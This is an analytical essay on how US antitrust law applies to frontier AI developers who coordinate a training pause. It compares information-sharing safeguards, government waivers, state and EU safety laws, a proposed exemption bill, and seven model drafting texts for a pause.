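Developers can reduce the antitrust risk of exchanging information by delaying it, combining it, publishing it or restricting who sees it. These steps would not protect a pause that a court considered an unlawful limit on output. They also make it harder for honest companies to confirm that their rivals have paused.

Delaying publication makes information less useful for coordinating future plans, but it also gives a cheater more time before it is caught. In the twelve-month pause described earlier, a cheater breaks even if its rival takes six months to notice. Suppose an auditor publishes figures for each quarter three months after the quarter ends. A developer that resumes training on the first day of a quarter has six months before anyone finds out, so it does as well as an honest developer and also keeps any lead it built in secret. A delay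 that satisfied the old safe harbour could therefore remove the deterrent against cheating.

Combining the companies' figures does not conceal them when only two take part, because each can subtract its own figure from the total. In a larger group, the auditor could limit its report to whether every member had stopped. That would be enough for a simple reciprocal pause, since each company resumes if any other does. But honest companies could not identify a cheater or put pressure on it, and one mistaken report could end the pause for everybody. Four developers of the kind METR studied would also have been too few to meet the old five-company condition.

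Publishing the information gives customers the same access as rivals, so a plaintiff would find it harder to call the exchange private coordination. Publication offers less protection if only competitors could use the details, as the FTC alleged about the Valassis earnings call. It also gives the information to developers outside the pause and to people looking for security weaknesses. A company that expects its answers to become public will probably tell the evaluator less or redact more, as Anthropic did with METR's findings.

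Restricted teams may be the safeguard that limits an evaluation least, because an evaluator can examine current information in detail without passing it on. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality. When METR tests an unreleased model, it lets only the researchers directly involved see the model's outputs or information about its capabilities, its developer and the timing of tests. They refer to the model by an animal codename. METR also warns its staff that even saying they lack access to something can reveal information. A developer could use a similar team to receive an auditor's findings, provided that nobody on the team helped decide prices or release dates.

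This secrecy means that researchers studying one company may not notice a pattern that also appears at another, and outsiders have to trust a small group whose evidence they can't inspect. The secrecy also depends on the evaluator's security. According to METR (2026), attackers stole a key to public models in March 2026. In May, attackers searched METR's systems for weaknesses and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection it had left exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it called them near misses and spent more on security afterward. A common auditor would be a more tempting target, because a single break-in could reveal the plans of every developer in the pause.

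## Government approval, waivers and legal duties

A government invitation does not give companies immunity from US antitrust law, but some other kinds of official involvement protect them, to widely varying degrees. A letter from the Justice Department mainly reassures companies about the Department's own enforcement plans, while a law that orders each developer to stop leaves almost nobody with an antitrust claim.

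| Government involvement | What it protects | Against whom | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies jointly ask for a law | The lobbying, and the effects of any law that results | All antitrust plaintiffs | A pause that begins before the law does |
| Justice Department business review letter | The plan the companies described | The Department, in practice | Suits by the FTC, states and customers |
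| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Federal and state antitrust plaintiffs, but only in part | Actual damages, injunctions, and limits on members' other research |
| Exemption, as proposed in July 2026 | Safety coordination, including joint delays | Most US antitrust plaintiffs | Anything whose purpose the companies cannot prove; foreign law |
| Law that sets the threshold | Each company's compliance | All US antitrust plaintiffs | Private deals that go beyond the law |

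### Lobbying together

In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court ruled for railroads that had paid for a publicity campaign against truckers and hidden their part in it. The decision established petitioning immunity, the protection for joint lobbying that *Pennington* later confirmed. Rival AI developers can therefore draft a bill for a mandatory pause and lobby for it together. If Congress passed it, their customers could not recover antitrust damages for the law's effects. The immunity does not cover sham petitioning, in which companies use the government process to harass a competitor and do not care about the result.

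Antitrust immunity for petitioning the government also doesn't cover joint action that companies take in the market to pressure it. Defense lawyers who boycotted court appointments won higher fees from the District of Columbia, but the Supreme Court denied them immunity because the harm came from the boycott, not from the law that followed. Developers who halted training together until Congress acted would lack immunity for the same reason.

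Petitioning a private body is also riskier than petitioning the government. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit recruited about 230 people to join a private fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. Many governments routinely adopted the association's electrical code, but the Supreme Court refused immunity for the harm the code caused in the market independently of government adoption. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could not assume immunity just because it hoped governments would adopt its rules.

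### A letter from the Justice Department

Companies can describe a plan to the Antitrust Division and ask whether it would sue. After investigating, the Division may state its current enforcement intentions in a business review letter. In 2000, for example, it told the Electric Power Research Institute that it did not intend to challenge a plan for energy companies to exchange information about cybersecurity threats. The FTC issues similar advisory opinions.

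The Division considers only proposed conduct, so a letter could not approve talks that have already taken place. The Division can also change its position later, though it says it has never brought a criminal case against companies that fully disclosed their plans in a review. A letter does not prevent others from suing. The *Buist* subscribers would still have had a case if the Department had approved the slowdown they allege, although the defendants could have cited the letter as evidence of good faith.

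A letter is therefore most useful for a testing program that is probably legal already. A company considering a long joint pause would need protection from customers seeking treble damages, and the Department cannot provide it.

### Joint research

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and later expanded, limits what customers can recover. Courts must judge a qualifying joint venture under the rule of reason. If its members notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual losses, plus interest and costs. In the earlier example of a $60 loss per subscriber, the maximum would fall from $180 to $60, before interest and costs.

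Alder and Birch's joint testing laboratory could probably qualify, but their pause probably could not. The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes most agreements that restrict members' other research or the marketing of products developed outside the venture. A promise to stop training new models restricts other research. The companies could register the laboratory and still face treble damages over the promise.

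Congress extended the Act to standards organizations in 2004, but the extension does not protect the companies that take part in them. To qualify, an organization must also follow open and balanced procedures, which might be difficult for a body run by three frontier developers.

### Why a legal duty is different

A law that imposes a threshold on each developer removes most of the agreement problem, because no developer has to promise a rival anything. In *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), landlords argued that the city's rent limits amounted to price fixing. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because the city had imposed the limits, the landlords had not agreed to them, and obeying the same law is not a conspiracy. It added that if landlords had banded together to stabilize rents, concern for their tenants would not have been a defense.

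The same pause could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on who decided it. If Congress required every developer to stop training when a model reached a specified level of cyber capability, Alder and Birch might stop on the same day for the same reason, and neither would need the other's assurance. A government inspector could check compliance without passing messages between them. The law would also address the competitive disadvantage of pausing alone, at least among the companies it covered.

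The government has to make the decision itself, however. In *California Retail Liquor Dealers Association v. Midcal Aluminum* (1980), the Supreme Court struck down a California system in which wine producers set resale prices and the state enforced them without reviewing whether they were reasonable. A state that let AI companies choose a common limit on the pace of development and then enforced it could face the same objection. Congress has more freedom because it can override its own antitrust laws. Courts have also found that close federal supervision can displace those laws, as the Supreme Court did for stockbrokers' fixed commissions in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975). That precedent might help a federally supervised body like the one Hassabis proposed, but not a purely private one.

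Even with a law in place, developers could violate Section 1 by agreeing on something the law left open. The European carmakers had to meet legal emissions limits, and the Commission fined them for agreeing not to compete on reducing emissions further than the law required.

Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that in June the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic models, including Fable 5, and asked OpenAI to limit its release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Anthropic had to obey the controls until the Commerce Department rescinded them at the end of the month. OpenAI had more choice, but a company that accepts a government's request on its own has still not made an agreement with a competitor. Lawmakers from both parties questioned the legal basis for the export controls, and a legal technology firm sued.

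A bill introduced that July would create a more formal power by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

### What developers must already do

California, New York and the European Union have all passed laws on frontier AI safety. These laws mostly require developers to have and follow a safety policy, which is much less than requiring them to pause.

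| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and its code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it applies | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, enforceable by the Commission since August 2026 |
| Who sets the danger thresholds | The developer | The developer | The developer, using criteria in the code |
| Main duty | Publish a framework and comply with it | Publish a framework and comply with it | Assess and reduce serious risks, and report to the EU's AI Office |
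| Can officials order a model withdrawn? | No | No | Yes, from the EU market |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The main duties in SB 53 apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. California can fine such a company if it promises in its published framework to halt at a certain threshold and then ignores that promise. But the company chooses the threshold, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

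New York came closer to limiting deployment directly. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought the law closer to California's, and the final version left out the ban.

The EU's code of practice has a stronger rule, under which a company may continue developing or selling a model only if it judges the serious risks acceptable. The code is voluntary, and each company defines what is acceptable. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. The underlying AI Act binds all five companies in Europe. The Commission can use it to restrict or recall a model, but that power covers only sales in Europe and would not stop a company from training a model elsewhere, such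 as in Texas.

Because these laws require developers to publish similar documents, developers can more easily explain why they all do so. The laws would not explain why several developers stopped work in the same week, unless each had crossed a threshold in its own framework.

Federal proposals have followed the same pattern. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). They later introduced part of it as a separate bill. That bill would require independent audits and transparency reports from large frontier developers, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*, but neither requirement is an order to pause.

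### The exemption bill

Congress has also considered letting developers agree to a pause themselves. Representative Bob Latta, an Ohio Republican, submitted an early version of this proposal in June 2026, reproduced in the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). Companies could exchange information to coordinate a delay, but they must first notify the Justice Department and the FTC. Either agency could remove their protection if it determined that the companies were acting in bad faith or unreasonably harming competition.

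On July 13, Senators Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, submitted a similar amendment to the annual defense bill (Congressional Record, 2026). Ten days later, they introduced a separate bill, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), with Latta and Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat. Its wording was more favorable to a pause because it would let companies "enter into agreements" to delay or limit the development, training or release of AI, rather than exchange information to coordinate a delay.

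The sponsors presented the bill mainly as a defense against Chinese companies that copy American models by harvesting their answers, a technique known as distillation. *The Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a one-page summary from Senator Adam Schiff's office, includes sharing threat information and assistance in its list of what companies could do, but not pausing. The sponsors' press release, *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), does mention delaying the deployment of high-risk models, and the bill's text covers training as well.

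Suppose Alder and Birch want to stop training models that can carry out cyberattacks. Under the bill, they would send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the specific risk and their planned limits. They could begin the next day without approval. The notice would stay secret, so customers might not learn of the pause from it.

If a customer sued, Alder and Birch would have to prove that they acted in good faith and that no more than an "insubstantial part" of what they did had another purpose. A message from an Alder executive welcoming the money saved on computing could become central to the case. The companies would probably have to hand over internal documents before proving their defense, so the exemption would not spare them much of the cost of a lawsuit. The Attorney General could also ask a court to stop the pause by showing that it was likely to increase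 AI security risks overall.

The bill covers risks including help with weapons, loss of human control, attacks on critical infrastructure and theft by hostile states. AI that improves itself counts if it creates a substantial risk of one of these harms. A general feeling that progress is too fast would not qualify. The bill would do little to help the *Buist* defendants, since they could not have sent notice under a law that did not exist.

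The bill says that its protection for sharing information does not permit price fixing, market allocation or boycotts, but it has no similar exclusion for agreements to delay. This omission is partly unavoidable, because a joint refusal to release a model might itself be called a boycott. But companies could also agree to restrict access to their models, including for start-ups that depend on them. A start-up that was cut off would have to rely on the purpose test.

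The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, according to PolicySoup's *S. 5105 (119th)* (2026), and there is no sign that it has advanced. Senators initially had more success with the defense bill, securing a narrow exemption in it earlier in the year, as Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. By mid-September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, considered the chance of any AI legislation before the midterm elections essentially gone. Congress had not enacted an exemption by early December.

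### The agencies' inquiry

The Justice Department and the FTC could help without waiting for Congress. On February 23, 2026, they opened their inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which favors free markets, asked them to create safe harbours for work on AI safety and security. It said the agencies' 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, which is still in force, covers technical details such as threat signatures but doesn't adequately address newer problems such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards).

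Even this request would not clearly protect a pause. The institute endorsed a proposal by Alden Abbott, a former FTC general counsel, for safe harbours that would exclude "naked agreements on price, output, wages, or customer allocation", and a bare agreement to stop releasing models limits output.

The attorneys general of eleven states and the District of Columbia opposed exceptions for particular industries, according to *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley. They also argued that using an intermediary or combining companies' data should not automatically make an information exchange lawful. The group included the attorneys general of California and New York, which require frontier developers to publish safety frameworks. Those two evidently do not think safety work needs special treatment under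 antitrust law.

The agencies had not issued new guidance when Wiley published its alert on August 13, and antitrust specialists were still asking for it in November.

### What officials objected to

FTC Chair Andrew Ferguson was satisfied with competition between AI developers before they asked for a waiver. In August he called it "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). He was more worried about chips, power and construction. This view helps explain his reluctance about a waiver, because a joint slowdown would restrain the rivalry he thought was working. He later suggested that asking for both regulation and a waiver was contradictory, but it is less so than he suggested, since a company might want a waiver only until a law is in place.

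The White House was suspicious of the companies before the waiver debate began. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy", meaning an attempt to shape regulation for its own benefit. A year later the administration dismissed the exemption request as "moat-digging". Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver, but Law360 describes the companies as asking Congress and regulators for a broad one that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

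On September 15, two Republican senators also criticized the idea of an antitrust exemption for AI companies, according to Mark (2026), in *Smackdown for AI companies seeking ‘antitrust exemption’*. That same day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was pressing congressional leaders for a vote on his AI bill with Democrat Richard Blumenthal, according to Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Hawley wanted Congress to regulate the companies instead of waiting for them to regulate one another.

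### Do developers need a waiver?

Supporters of a narrow waiver argue that legal uncertainty discourages useful work even when that work would be lawful. Schnabel and Crane (2026), in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, support the July bill for this reason, though Schnabel leads an institute that endorsed the bill and so is not a neutral observer. Felstead had suggested in Lawfare in March that Congress could copy the existing exemption for sharing information about cyber threats, which is roughly what the sponsors did. Anthropic had already asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination in 2023, so its concern is harder to dismiss as an excuse invented for the September slowdown debate.

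Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and the Future of Life Institute also endorsed the bill. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the sponsors' list, though that doesn't mean they opposed it.

Most of the antitrust experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce surveyed in November rejected an exemption. Several wanted agency guidance or a business review letter instead, and one thought a standards organization could address safety under existing law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as a pretext for anticompetitive standards. The survey provides a useful range of arguments but is poor evidence of how widely experts hold them, because the Chamber chose the contributors and did not publish their names or number.

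The two sides are partly discussing different conduct. Existing law is probably enough for shared tests, warnings about attacks and published research, and guidance could reassure cautious lawyers about all three. It may not be enough for a binding joint pause. One of the Chamber's own experts pointed out that *National Society of Professional Engineers* may prevent agencies and courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Guidance cannot change a Supreme Court precedent, so companies that want an enforceable agreement to pause would need Congress to change the law.

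Critics of a waiver worry that the largest companies would use it to protect themselves. Hanley and Rao, who called the request a ruse, proposed a way in the Washington Monthly to structure safety talks without an exemption until the federal government provides better leadership. Like the Chamber's majority, they assume that companies can usefully discuss safety under present law. Their proposal is less useful to anyone who thinks a long pause is urgent.

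The objection about incumbents is stronger against some agreements than others. If only the leading developers paused, smaller companies could catch up, so the pause would be a poor way to protect the leaders' position. The leaders would gain more from a rule that also held back their challengers, or from an agreement to restrict access to models that start-ups need. They might also benefit from an agreement that let them all spend less without losing customers. The July bill's purpose test is meant to exclude such deals, but it depends on evidence of motive, most of which is in the companies' own files.

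A direct legal duty avoids that inquiry into motives, though incumbents can influence a law just as they can influence an agreement. Legislators would at least have to vote on the threshold in public, and smaller developers could argue against it before the vote. The July bill, by contrast, would let the companies choose the limits themselves and keep their notice to the government secret.

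## Seven ways to draft a pause, compared

The seven model texts below describe roughly the same pause. In each, a developer called Alder stops training any "attack-capable" model until Alder has working safeguards. A model is attack-capable if it can break into well-protected networks without human guidance. Birch and Cedar are Alder's rivals. Real documents would be much longer, but these contain the terms that matter most to an antitrust court.

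1. Own threshold: "Alder will stop training any attack-capable model until Alder's safety board finds that its safeguards work. Alder may change this policy if it publishes the change and its reasons."
2. Loosening clause: the own threshold, plus "Alder may relax this rule if another developer releases an attack-capable model without comparable safeguards."
3. Prediction: "If the other leading developers verifiably stopped training attack-capable models, we expect that Alder would stop too."
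4. Offer: "Alder will stop training attack-capable models on March 1 if Birch and Cedar announce by February 15 that they will do the same. If either resumes before its safeguards pass an independent test, Alder will resume too."
5. Auditor contracts: "Alder will stop training attack-capable models when the Auditor reports that any participating developer has built one, and will resume when the Auditor certifies Alder's safeguards." Birch and Cedar each sign a matching contract with the Auditor.
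6. Pact: "Alder, Birch and Cedar shall stop training attack-capable models when an independent evaluator finds that any of them has built one. Each may resume when the evaluator certifies its safeguards. A party that breaks this promise shall pay each of the others $1 billion."
7. Suspended pact: the pact, plus "This agreement is void until a federal statute, or an official approval that gives the parties immunity, takes effect. Until then each party shall decide alone what to train."

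| Version | Settled law | Still argument | Plaintiff's likely evidence | Best defense | Assurance for rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own threshold | The text alone is not an agreement | Little | Messages showing that rivals chose the threshold together, or a pause the policy did not require | Alder's own test results explain the pause | Low, because Alder judges itself and can change the rule |
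| Loosening clause | The text alone is not an agreement | Whether it works as a warning to rivals | The clause, and executives' explanations of it | Rivals promised nothing, and loosening puts more products on the market | Low |
| Prediction | The text alone is not an agreement | Whether it is an invitation to collude | The statement, followed by similar pauses | It has no terms and promises nothing | Very low |
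| Offer | There is no agreement unless a rival accepts | Whether a rival can accept just by pausing, and whether a public safety offer is an invitation to collude | The text, and the timing of rivals' replies | Nobody accepted, or each rival stopped for its own reasons | Moderate, if rivals can check |
| Auditor contracts | Each developer has an agreement with the Auditor | Whether the developers also have one with each other, which is likely | Matching contracts in which one company's result stops another | Independent, objective tests justify the rule of reason | High |
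| Pact | The developers have an agreement | Whether the per se rule applies | The signed document | The pause is a narrow part of a joint testing program | High, though a court may not enforce the penalty |
| Suspended pact | Signing it gives the parties no immunity | Whether a suspended promise restrains trade | Drafts, messages and any early slowdown | Nobody has promised to do anything yet | Very low now, very high once the condition is met |

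### What a company can promise alone

Anthropic's current training delay is close to a threshold that a company sets for itself, since Anthropic alone decides whether its safeguards are good enough to resume in January. The delay let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Those repairs would be useful evidence in court because they benefit Anthropic whether or not OpenAI or Google slows down.

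Anthropic separately waits 14 days before it uses a new model to build better ones, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The gap suggests roughly how much longer a company might wait if its rivals had to wait as long. It could also become evidence in a lawsuit if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all adopted a 60-day wait in the same month without a law requiring it. A plaintiff would ask why each was suddenly willing to accept a delay that Anthropic had not adopted alone.

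The loosening clause also leaves the decision with Alder, but its trigger needs careful wording. The model text refers to a product on the market, which Alder can observe as any customer could. If the clause instead let Alder relax its rule when rivals "fail to comply", a plaintiff would ask what the rivals had to comply with. Unless a law applied, an obvious answer would be an understanding among the developers.

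Executives can also weaken a careful clause by how they explain it. When Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause alone, its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. That is a reasonable explanation for wanting more freedom, but if Anthropic later paused for a year, a plaintiff could quote Kaplan to argue that the company must have expected its competitors to pause too.

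The prediction gives rivals even less to rely on, because Alder hasn't promised to stop under any circumstances. Its legal risk depends partly on its context. In a June essay, which Felstead quotes, Anthropic wrote that a meaningful pause would involve several labs "agreeing to stop under the same conditions". If the labs then stopped, a plaintiff would first cite the word "agreeing" as evidence of an agreement.

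Plaintiffs may also use a statement that asks the government, rather than a rival, to act. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the *Buist* complaint traces the alleged coordination back to July's *Pacing the Frontier* petition, citing the petition's line about the pressure on companies not to slow down alone. The petition is weak evidence of a deal because it asked for government help, but the plaintiffs can use it to argue that the defendants wanted a joint slowdown two months before Amodei proposed one.

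### Offers, contracts and penalties

The offer is the first of the seven texts that Birch and Cedar can accept, and they might need very few words to do so. In September, Altman said about evaluators that OpenAI "will do the same" (Constantin 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). If Birch's chief executive gave that reply to Alder's offer, she would probably complete an agreement.

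The auditor contracts avoid any direct exchange between the developers, but each developer still stops because of what another has built. Felstead says it may be worth exploring whether a common auditor could count as a standard-setting body, which would bring its standards work under the rule of reason. That would help the Auditor more than Alder, because the protection for standards bodies does not cover the companies that take part in them.

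The pact appears to give rivals the most assurance, but its penalty may be worth much less than $1 billion. American courts generally refuse to enforce a contract term if doing so would carry out an antitrust violation. If Birch broke the pact and Alder sued for the money, Birch could reply that the pact was an illegal limit on output, and Alder's own claim would be the best evidence that Alder had agreed to it.

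A penalty has to be larger if a court might not enforce it. In the payoff example of a twelve-month pause, a company that cheated for eight months before its rival noticed received 40, compared with 36 for an honest company. A penalty worth more than 4 would remove that gain if the cheater were certain to pay. If the chance of enforcement were only one in four, the penalty would have to be worth more than 16.

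The companies could deposit the money with an escrow agent, so Alder would not have to sue to collect it. But Birch might then sue to get its deposit back, and the deposit would be further evidence that the companies meant to bind one another. In practice the pact would depend mostly on quick detection and the threat that everyone would resume, and the auditor contracts can provide both without a penalty.

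### Why the suspended pact still carries risk

Nobody has to pause under the suspended pact until the law allows it, so Alder can argue that it restrains nothing. A plaintiff would answer that three rivals have already settled how they will limit output. Under the Justice Department manual that Felstead quotes, the agreement itself is the criminal offense, and no further act is required. On the text alone, Alder seems to have the better argument, because for now the companies have agreed only that each will decide for itself. But the cases about cinemas, toys and coupons offer little guidance, because they all concerned restraints that firms had carried out or were trying to start.

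The negotiations are a bigger problem. To write the pact, the companies would have to discuss what counts as an attack-capable model, how soon each might build one and how long each could pause. By the time they signed, Alder might know that Birch had no major model due before the summer. The suspension clause postpones the pause, but Alder could use that knowledge at once, perhaps by delaying a release or a price cut.

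A plaintiff would look for a slowdown that began before the condition was met. Even without one, the exchange of plans might be unlawful, and a judge who let a claim proceed could order the companies to hand over their drafts and messages. Petitioning immunity would protect their joint request for a law, but probably not an exchange of training schedules that the request did not require. A later statute might not help either. For example, the exemption bill introduced in July 2026 would require companies to notify the government before acting.

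If a pact is conditional on "official approval", that has to mean something that gives immunity, not just a promise by the current administration not to sue. American approval would not cover Europe, where, as Constantin puts it, there is "nobody to ask" for a waiver. A pact that covered training worldwide might need a second condition for European law.

The wait could also be long, because the Trump administration has already dismissed the companies' request for an exemption. During that time, the companies would keep whatever they had learned about each other's plans, and rivals would have no assurance that anyone would stop. If the condition were met, the suspended pact would become the strongest of the seven, because a court could then enforce the penalty.

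The companies could avoid much of the antitrust risk by writing a bill instead of a contract. They could lobby together for a common threshold, while each told officials separately and in confidence when it expected to reach it. They would have to give up private bargaining over the details, which is what a plaintiff would most want to investigate.

### The clauses that do the work

| Clause | Wording with less antitrust risk | Wording with more antitrust risk | Assurance lost with the safer wording |
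|---|---|---|---|
| Addressee | The public, customers and regulators | Named rivals | Rivals cannot tell whose restraint would matter to Alder |
| Trigger | Alder's own test result | A rival's test result or announcement | Alder and Birch may stop at different times |
| Condition | None | Rivals stop too | Alder will promise only what it can afford to do alone |
| Discretion | Alder judges its own safeguards | The parties are bound by a common judgment | Alder can approve weak safeguards |
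| Duration | Until Alder's safeguards work | Until the parties agree to resume | Rivals do not know when Alder will be back |
| Exit | Alder may leave by publishing its reasons | Alder needs its rivals' consent or must warn them first | Alder can leave when the pause becomes expensive |
| Penalty | Owed to a regulator or public fund | Owed to rivals | Rivals depend on somebody else to collect |
| Statement of independence | Describes how Alder makes its decision alone | Only denies that there is an agreement | Alder's decision-makers learn less about rivals |

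The condition usually matters most. If Alder rewrites its own threshold as an open letter to Birch, Birch has nothing to accept. The same is true if Alder also promises to pay $1 billion to a public fund should it break the rule, although that makes its promise firmer. But if Alder adds the words "provided that Birch stops too", it has made an offer, even if it changes nothing else.

Removing the condition that rivals also pause does not always remove the agreement. If Alder, Birch and Cedar signed a joint contract in which each promised to stop whenever its own model became attack-capable, none would be waiting for the others, but they would still have an agreement because each would owe its promise to its rivals. A drafter therefore has to consider who receives the promise as well as what triggers it.

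Alder's freedom to decide when its safeguards are adequate helps show that it never committed itself to Birch. But if a court finds an agreement anyway, the same freedom makes the pause look less like a response to a specific danger. Fixed tests, an outside judge and a time limit would then serve Alder better. The safest wording therefore differs between a policy that Alder applies alone and a joint pause. A developer that combines terms from both may end up with a document that is weak evidence both that it acted alone and that it was responding to a specific danger.

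Exit terms create a similar problem. Requiring Alder to give rivals 30 days' notice before resuming would reassure them that it was not secretly getting ahead, but it would also tell them a month in advance when competition would return. Alder could instead make a public announcement when it resumed, but Birch and Cedar would then have no time to prepare.

### When a disclaimer fails

A company's conduct may be better evidence of how it made a decision than its statement that it acted independently. Suppose Alder states in its policy that it "acts independently of all other developers". In April its safety board finds that the safeguards work, but Alder's chief executive keeps training on hold and writes to Birch, "We're staying down as long as you are." A court would have little reason to give the policy more weight than the message. The judge in *Texas v. BlackRock* likewise treated the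 asset managers' statements of independence as one side of a factual dispute.

The text can also contradict itself. If Alder added the same disclaimer to its offer, the offer would still make Alder's pause depend on Birch and Cedar. The disclaimer would be true only in the sense that Alder was free to make the offer, as companies are free to enter most contracts.

A disclaimer is more useful when it describes a procedure the company follows. Alder could state that its safety board receives no nonpublic information about rivals and records the reasons for each decision before Alder contacts any rival. Dated records would then support the claim. A disclaimer that staff ignored could hurt Alder, because a plaintiff might argue, as the *Buist* plaintiffs do about the waiver request, that the company had recognized the risk.

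### Felstead's ranking

Felstead assesses the four versions of coordinated pausing that Alaga and Schuett proposed. From least to most risky, his assessments amount to this ranking:

1. A pause that the law requires, which does not violate antitrust law.
2. A purely voluntary pause, which raises little concern.
3. Separate contracts with a mutual auditor, which are more defensible than a pact but may still work like a joint limit on output.
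4. A formal pausing agreement, which carries a serious risk of per se treatment.

The comparison of the seven texts mostly supports Felstead's ranking, but his voluntary category is too broad. The company's own threshold, the prediction and the offer are all voluntary until somebody accepts, yet the offer alone might prompt an FTC case and could become an agreement within hours. Felstead limits the low risk to truly voluntary decisions made without any express or implied agreement, so he has made no legal mistake. But a company that read only the ranking might think any public statement was safe if nobody signed anything.

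He may also overstate the gap between the auditor contracts and the pact. An independent auditor and objective tests might help justify applying the rule of reason, but developers in Alaga and Schuett's pausing agreement could make the same argument, since they also hire a third party to test their models. The main difference is that under the auditor contracts, developers sign with the auditor instead of one another. That may make the agreement among them harder to prove, but it gives a court little reason to think the pause itself is less harmful.

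The suspended pact falls between his categories. It resembles a formal agreement while the companies negotiate it, and is closer to a legally authorized pause once its condition is met. The experts consulted by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce also differed on when joint safety work becomes legally risky. At least one thought companies needed an exemption or guidance for "any explicit coordination", which would include the auditor contracts, while another was content with the ordinary rule of reason.

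### Does whatever makes a pause work also prove the agreement?

Felstead thinks so, and names commitment, notice, verification and consequences for cheating. He is right about the pact, in which all four appear as duties that the developers owe one another. But a company can adopt a version of each without involving a rival:

- It can commit itself to the public.
- It can notify everyone at once that it has stopped.
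- It can let outside evaluators verify the pause and publish what they find.
- It can owe a penalty to a regulator or public fund.

None of these proves an agreement with a competitor, but they become evidence of one when a company supplies them in exchange for the same from its rivals. Felstead's claim is therefore stronger for a pause that no company would begin alone than for one that each company has its own reason to begin.

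A "bonded threshold" would use this difference. Alder would keep its own threshold, let embedded evaluators publish whether it had stopped, and sign a contract with an independent foundation to forfeit $1 billion if it broke the rule. That contract is an agreement between separate parties, but the foundation does not compete with Alder, and Birch and Cedar could keep selling whatever they liked. Birch would learn much more about Alder's restraint than it could from an ordinary policy. If Birch adopted a similar bond, Alder would want records showing that the two had not arranged it together.

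Parallel steps like these are easier to explain when officials have recommended them. Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence has advocated industry-wide steps similar to Anthropic's embedded evaluators. That recommendation gives a developer a reason to admit evaluators other than wanting its rivals to do the same, but it would not excuse a side deal about when to train.

Bonded thresholds work less well when one company is ahead. Suppose Alder builds an attack-capable model on January 1, Birch would build one on April 1, and Alder's engineers need four months to develop safeguards. Alder stops until May 1. If Birch can then use Alder's safeguards, it stops only for April. Under the pact, both would stop for four months. Bonded thresholds put most of the delay on the leader, and Alder would know this when setting its threshold.

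A second design uses short, renewable pauses. Alder stops for two weeks without asking anything of Birch, publishes the danger it has found, and then decides whether to renew the pause. If Birch tests its own model and publicly stops too, Alder can consider that when deciding. Each company risks only two weeks at a time, and the law allows rivals to watch one another. The design begins to fail if they exchange private assurances before each renewal. It also does little good if Alder cannot see whether Birch has stopped training.

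Developers might also agree to a pause but try to limit its harm to competition. The federal guidelines that the agencies withdrew in 2024 had "safety zones" for collaborations unlikely to hurt competition. One covered joint research if at least three other independent efforts could serve as close substitutes, and another covered collaborators with no more than 20% of a market. Neither protected agreements that were illegal per se. Felstead doubts that these limits would help frontier labs. A joint pause within the research safety zone may also achieve little, because at least three comparable efforts would still be running.

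Felstead would rather have Congress amend the joint-research law to permit pauses linked to specific risks through a "transparent, time-limited, and reviewable process". Developers could include those features in a pact today, which might make it easier to defend under the rule of reason, but the pact would still be an agreement.
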